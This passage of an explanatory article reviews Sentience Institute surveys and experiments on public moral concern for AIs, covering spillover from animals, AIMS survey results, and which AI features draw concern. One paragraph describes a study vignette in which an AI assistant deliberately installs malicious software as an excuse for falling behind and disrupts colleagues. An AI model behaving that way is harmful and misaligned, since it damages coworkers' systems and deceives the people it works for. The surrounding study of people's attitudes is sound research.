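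This would be expected if concern spreads from animals to AIs, but other explanations fit equally well. Some people may be more compassionate than others and so care more about both animals and AIs, without either concern causing the other. Some respondents agree with almost any statement that sounds kind. The questions about AIs also came before those about animals, so people may have tried to keep their later answers consistent with their earlier ones. Pauketat and colleagues called spillover a possibility and wrote that their results did not directly support causal conclusions. To show spillover, researchers would have to raise concern for animals in a randomly chosen group and then see whether its members cared more about AIs than the other participants did.

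Manoli and Pauketat cite a study in which five- and seven-year-olds who had a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. But families choose whether to own a dog, so this too is a correlation. The robot also looked like a dog, and the two researchers found little evidence that concern carries over to AIs that share few or no features with the original being, such as a language model without a body. They also warn that good intentions may not lead to action. In research on the environment, adopting one green habit makes people more likely to intend to adopt others, but not necessarily to do so.

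The treatment of animals may also be a discouraging precedent for AI. According to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), people might come to see AIs as sentient and still give them little moral status, just as many people accept that animals are sentient but still treat them badly.

Experiments have shown an unwelcome kind of spillover among AIs. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked participants to read about an AI or human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant followed standard procedure. In the other, it deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and disrupted its colleagues' work. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much moral concern the assistant and others of its kind deserved.

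In the first study (720 participants), one assistant's wrongdoing lowered concern for all assistants of the same type, from 3.82 to 3.45 for chatbots and from 5.89 to 5.53 for humans. In the second (684 participants), the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the questions were about AIs or humans in general. Concern for AIs fell from 4.28 to 3.65, while the drop in concern for humans, from 6.59 to 6.34, was not statistically significant. Participants who read about the AI's misconduct also expected AIs in general to behave worse.

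Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as very similar to one another but know from experience how much humans vary. If so, a few AI scandals could undo some of the goodwill that Dello-Iacovo hoped animal advocacy would create. Their experiments compared bad behaviour only with neutral behaviour, so they do not show whether one AI's good deeds would improve people's attitudes toward other AIs.

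No published experiment seems to have raised people's concern for animals and then measured their concern for AIs. Manoli and colleagues mention one that came fairly close, in which Lima and others tried to raise support for AI rights in several ways, including telling people about the rights of other nonhuman entities. In January 2026, Pauketat listed a study of spillover in interactions with robots in Japan among the institute's current projects. The AI's own features also seem to matter. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people routinely leave AIs out of the moral circle, but show more concern when researchers emphasise an AI's human-likeness, kindness, autonomy or capacity for experience.

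### Do AIs absorb people's attitudes to animals?

Dello-Iacovo's claim that AI may inherit society's values has become easier to test since 2022. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) describes language models that reproduce common justifications for harming farmed animals. The models often accepted or elaborated on such statements about pigs, cows and chickens, but almost always refused to when the statements were about cats, dogs and dolphins. When they had to choose between saving one human and saving many animals, they favoured the human more consistently than people did. On a standard questionnaire, however, most of the models scored as slightly less speciesist than the average person. The findings broadly fit the concern in the essay about AI arriving while animal farming is still normal.

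Training can change these attitudes. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small language model on a few thousand artificial documents that presented concern for animals as a normal part of good decisions. The documents never mentioned compassion for humans, but the model's answers were also more compassionate towards humans than those of a model trained on documents about urban density (*p* = 0.007). This spillover from animals to humans suggests that what people write about animals could affect an AI's values more widely, though it does not show that people who care about animals will care about AIs.

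The model's score on a test of compassion for animals fell from 76.8% straight after this training to 47.9% after a further 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction training. The improvement in compassion towards humans survived further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh concluded that developers may need to take deliberate steps to preserve such values through the rest of training. They used only one small model and did not correct for the number of statistical tests they ran.

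## What the institute's surveys and experiments found about attitudes to AI

Janet Pauketat, Ali Ladak and Jacy Reese Anthis ran most of the institute's research on attitudes to AI, and Jamie Harris and Justin Bullock joined them on some studies. Dello-Iacovo worked on editing and publicity. According to the acknowledgements, he edited all three reports on the institute's AIMS survey and was one of three editors of *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, a later blog post for policymakers. He made the header images for the 2023 reports with an image generator. The press release on the results, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, listed his email address for questions. None of the acknowledgements credit him with designing the surveys or analyzing the data.

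### How the survey works

The institute has published results from two waves of the main survey and a one-off supplement, each with a new sample of US adults.

| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main survey | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 942 |
| Main survey | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 1,109 |
| Supplement | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | 1,082 |

For the first wave, the polling company Ipsos filled quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the census, so respondents from under-represented groups counted for more. Weighting makes the results somewhat less precise, so the 1,232 answers from 2021 were only as informative as 942 from a perfectly balanced sample.

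The institute gave a margin of error of about three percentage points, which covers only chance variation. People who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and income, and weighting by census categories cannot correct for this.

Pauketat and colleagues gave respondents definitions of the main terms. They defined "robots/AIs" as intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a body, that may exist now or in the future, and used the institute's usual definition of "sentience". They did not define "moral circle" or "welfare", and acknowledged that some people may have misunderstood those terms.

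The supplement, which Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) described in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, was mostly about risk and regulation. It reused some of the main survey's moral questions without the word "sentient". It also asked whether people had heard of AI companies and systems, including a few invented ones, such as "Talos Systems", to identify respondents who claimed to have heard of everything.

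### Sentient AIs in principle

In 2021, people were generous towards sentient AIs when the statement was vague or was about cruelty, and much less so when it was about law or priorities. Pauketat and colleagues reported these levels of agreement:

| Statement | Agreed in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain on them | 81.56% |
| Sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect | 74.91% |
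| Physically damaging sentient AIs without their consent is wrong | 67.77% |
| I support welfare standards for sentient AIs | 58.98% |
| Sentient AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle | 48.25% |
| I support granting legal rights to sentient AIs | 37.16% |
| AI welfare is one of the world's most important social issues | 30.31% |

In the same survey, 80% agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans, so most people evidently did not take "respect" to mean equality. Few were willing to join a demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AIs.

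These percentages exclude respondents who chose "no opinion", about 17% on the average question about how to treat sentient AIs. If that share was the same for the questions on respect and the moral circle, about 62% of the whole sample agreed with the first and 40% with the second.

The figure for respect looks much higher than in an earlier US survey by Martínez and Winter (2021), in which only about a third of people leaned towards legal personhood for sentient AI. Most of the gap is probably due to wording. People can support respect for AI without giving anything up or committing to a policy, while personhood is a specific legal status that they may associate with lawsuits and voting. When Pauketat and colleagues asked about legal rights, support was 37%, close to Martínez and Winter's result.

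The word "sentient" also matters a lot to these results, because someone who thinks machines will never feel anything can still agree that torturing a machine that feels pain would be wrong. The supplement partly tests this. Most people still thought that AIs in general deserve respect and that torturing them is wrong, but only 43% supported welfare standards. Some of the difference from the 59% in 2021 may be due to questions about the dangers of AI earlier in the supplement.

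Before collecting the data, the researchers registered their predictions as 80% credible intervals, ranges that should contain the true answer four times out of five. On questions about moral concern for AIs, they overestimated 6 results and underestimated 18. Sentience Institute told donors that this was a reason to "positively update", or become more hopeful about public attitudes. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus erred in the same direction.

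A well-calibrated forecaster should miss a fifth of the time, but about equally often in each direction. If high and low misses were equally likely and independent, a split as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time. But the questions overlap heavily, so a forecaster who misjudged the public's general mood would get many of them wrong at once. The published predictions also came from only two of the four forecasters, because the other two had counted "somewhat agree" differently.

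### Before and after ChatGPT

The institute used the 2023 wave to compare opinion before and after ChatGPT, and found that most of it had barely changed. Pauketat and colleagues found significant changes in only 9 of 93 comparisons, after correcting for the number of tests because about five would pass the usual threshold by chance alone. People felt more threatened by AI, attributed more of a mind to current AIs (especially the ability to think analytically), and thought sentient AI more likely within a century.

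In 2023, 20% of people thought that some AIs were already sentient and 10% thought ChatGPT was, with another 37% unsure in each case. The 20% figure was about the same as in 2021, so ChatGPT does not seem to have persuaded many people that sentient AI existed.

Pauketat wrote in 2026 that moral concern for AI welfare had "significantly increased" from 2021 to 2023. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 75% to 71% over the same period, but this decline was not statistically significant. The two results come from different measures. For "moral concern", respondents rated how much concern they should show for 11 kinds of AI, such as cleaning robots, personal assistants and digital copies of human brains. The statement about respect belongs to a separate set on the treatment of sentient AIs.

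The original report described a narrower increase in concern than later summaries did. Pauketat and colleagues named a significant increase for only one kind of AI, the animal-like companion robot. They described the increases for other AIs, and in support for banning sentient AI, as changes in raw scores that might not last.

The press release made stronger claims, reporting significant increases in moral concern and support for bans, and that people now expected sentient AI significantly sooner. In the full report, the median estimate had fallen from ten years to five, but the drop was not statistically significant.

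A small change to the questionnaire may have contributed to that fall. In 2021, respondents entered 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and −1 if they thought it already was. The 2023 survey swapped the two codes. Someone who carelessly typed 0 to mean "now" in 2021 would have been counted as answering "never" and excluded from the median. In 2023, the same answer would have lowered the median.

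More waves of the survey should show which changes lasted. Anthis reported that the institute was collecting data again in late 2024, and Pauketat mentioned another wave and a supplement in 2025. In August 2026, the survey's own page still pointed to the 2023 data release, so the published trend has two points.

### Support for slowing or banning AI

In the supplement, 71% of people with an opinion supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 63% supported banning AI that is smarter than humans. About 70% wanted a global ban on developing sentient AI.

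In 2021, 58% supported a ban on sentient AI, but this figure probably isn't comparable with the 70%. The 70% seems to come from the supplement, which emphasized risk, and a 12-point rise in the main survey would very likely have been statistically significant.

Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey puts forward, inflated some of these numbers. When asked about regulation, 71% said they supported it, but when the researchers reversed the question, 37% said they opposed it, which adds up to 108%. If the bias raised both answers equally, real support was about 67%, halfway between 71% and the 63% implied by the reversed question.

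That is still a clear majority, but the result was weaker when the question didn't ask people to agree with a statement. Asked about the pace of AI development, 49% said it was too fast, 30% said it was fine, 2% said it was too slow and 19% were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, about 60% said it was too fast.

The moral questions have no such check, because nearly all the statements about treating sentient AIs well are worded in the AIs' favour. Pauketat and colleagues were somewhat reassured that people also agreed with less kind statements, such as that AIs should be subservient. This helps to rule out people trying to look good, but not agreement bias, since someone who agrees with everything would agree with those statements too. The low support for legal rights is better evidence that people were reading the questions.

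#### Trust

In Sentience Institute's surveys, 23% of people trusted AI companies to put safety over profits, 49% did not and 29% were unsure. *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, the institute's short summary of the surveys, also reports whether people trust an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. It lists 27% who do, 27% who are not sure and 26% who do not. The 26% is probably a misprint for 46%, because these figures add up to 80%, while the other sets of answers in the summary add up to about 100%. With 46%, distrust would be well ahead of trust instead of about level with it.

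People wanted governments to regulate AI even though they trusted governments less than any other part of the AI system they rated, including companies, engineers and algorithms. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) examined this using AIMS data. Support for regulation was higher among people with more faith in governments' power to regulate, and among those with less trust in AI companies and the technology itself. People can think a government handles AI badly and still believe that only it can restrain the companies. The study is correlational, so it cannot show that losing trust in companies makes people want regulation.

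#### Concern about AI and concern for AIs

The supplement also reported that people who saw AI as more dangerous tended to attribute less of a mind to language models and to care less about how people treat AIs. Pauketat and colleagues suggested that publicity about AI risk might reduce sympathy for AIs, and called for experiments to test this. Such an effect would be awkward for an institute interested in both safety and moral concern.

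They also wrote that every wave pointed to such a trade-off, which overstates the 2021 evidence. In that wave, caution about developing sentient AI was not correlated with moral consideration for it, although more cautious people did expect the welfare of AIs to matter less in future.

#### Other polls

Independent surveys have produced broadly similar results to AIMS on risk. The AI Policy Institute found that 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up. Agreement bias cannot easily explain this result, because respondents chose between two options. The supplement repeated three questions that the pollster YouGov had asked a few weeks earlier, and found slightly more concern about extinction and slightly more support for a six-month pause than YouGov had.

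A later survey, *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, found more worry about AI in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Its researchers expected over two-thirds of US adults to prefer statements about AI's risks to a statement in favour of accelerating AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of existing surveys, found support for governing AI and low to moderate trust in companies and governments.

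These sources are mostly about risk and regulation, so they do little to confirm AIMS's findings about the moral standing of sentient AIs. GovAI also warned against generalising from North America and Europe to the rest of the world, and AIMS covers only the United States.

### Who cares about AIs

In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) looked for traits associated with concern for AIs. They surveyed 300 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their sample was much smaller than the AIMS samples, but they asked more detailed questions about psychology.

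The strongest predictors were substratism, being a science fiction fan, positive emotions towards AIs, and techno-animism, the belief that artificial things can have spirits. Sentience Institute suggested that people with more favourable attitudes might become the strongest supporters of AI rights. They might also be the most vulnerable to the ELIZA effect, in which people read a mind into a simple program.

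Substratism means giving a being less moral weight because of what it is made of, such as silicon instead of living tissue. The idea is modelled on speciesism. AIMS measures it with the statements that artificial beings always count for less than humans and that humans may use them however they want.

Neither statement mentions materials. A person could agree with both because they believe that machines feel nothing, which is a view about the facts rather than a prejudice against silicon. The first statement is also very close to what the researchers were trying to predict, so it is unsurprising that people who think AIs count for less give them less consideration. To isolate substratism, a study would have to describe two beings with identical experiences that differ only in what they are made of.

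In the 2021 AIMS data, people who read or watched more about AI scored higher on five of the six measures of moral consideration, while owning an AI device was unrelated to all six. Stories may shape attitudes more than owning a device does, or people who already sympathise with robots may seek out stories about them.

### Which AIs people care about

In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) used a conjoint experiment to compare how much each of 11 features of an AI matters. Earlier studies had not made this kind of comparison.

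In this kind of experiment, participants rate several descriptions of AIs whose features vary at random. If half the AIs have a human-like body, any difference in average rating between the two halves must be due to the body, because the other features are spread evenly across both. Researchers can repeat the calculation for every feature and compare the effects on one scale.

The 1,163 participants rated how morally wrong it would be to harm each AI. All 11 features made harm seem more wrong. The largest effects came from a human-like physical body and from "prosociality", which covered expressing emotions, recognising them in others, cooperating and making moral judgements. Ladak and colleagues suggested that people may give the highest moral consideration only to AIs with good intentions, because people often see AIs as threatening.

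However, a body is poor evidence of sentience. If the results hold outside the laboratory, a company could win sympathy for a machine that feels nothing by giving it a friendly face, while a sentient system running on a server might get very little. But the participants read short descriptions, and people may respond differently to an AI they have used for months.

In the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues asked people about 14 capacities of language models and used factor analysis to find which answers rose and fell together. The capacities formed three groups: thinking and getting on with people, directing oneself, and having feelings. Friendliness was in the same group as analytical thinking, so people can apparently regard a chatbot as friendly without believing that it feels anything.

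Pauketat described a 2025 study by Ladak and others that went beyond language models and mapped perceptions of mind and morality across 14 AI and 12 non-AI entities. Its premise was that most social science treats AI as a single thing. The first AIMS survey had already suggested that attitudes vary with the kind of AI, as respondents showed more concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for video game characters.
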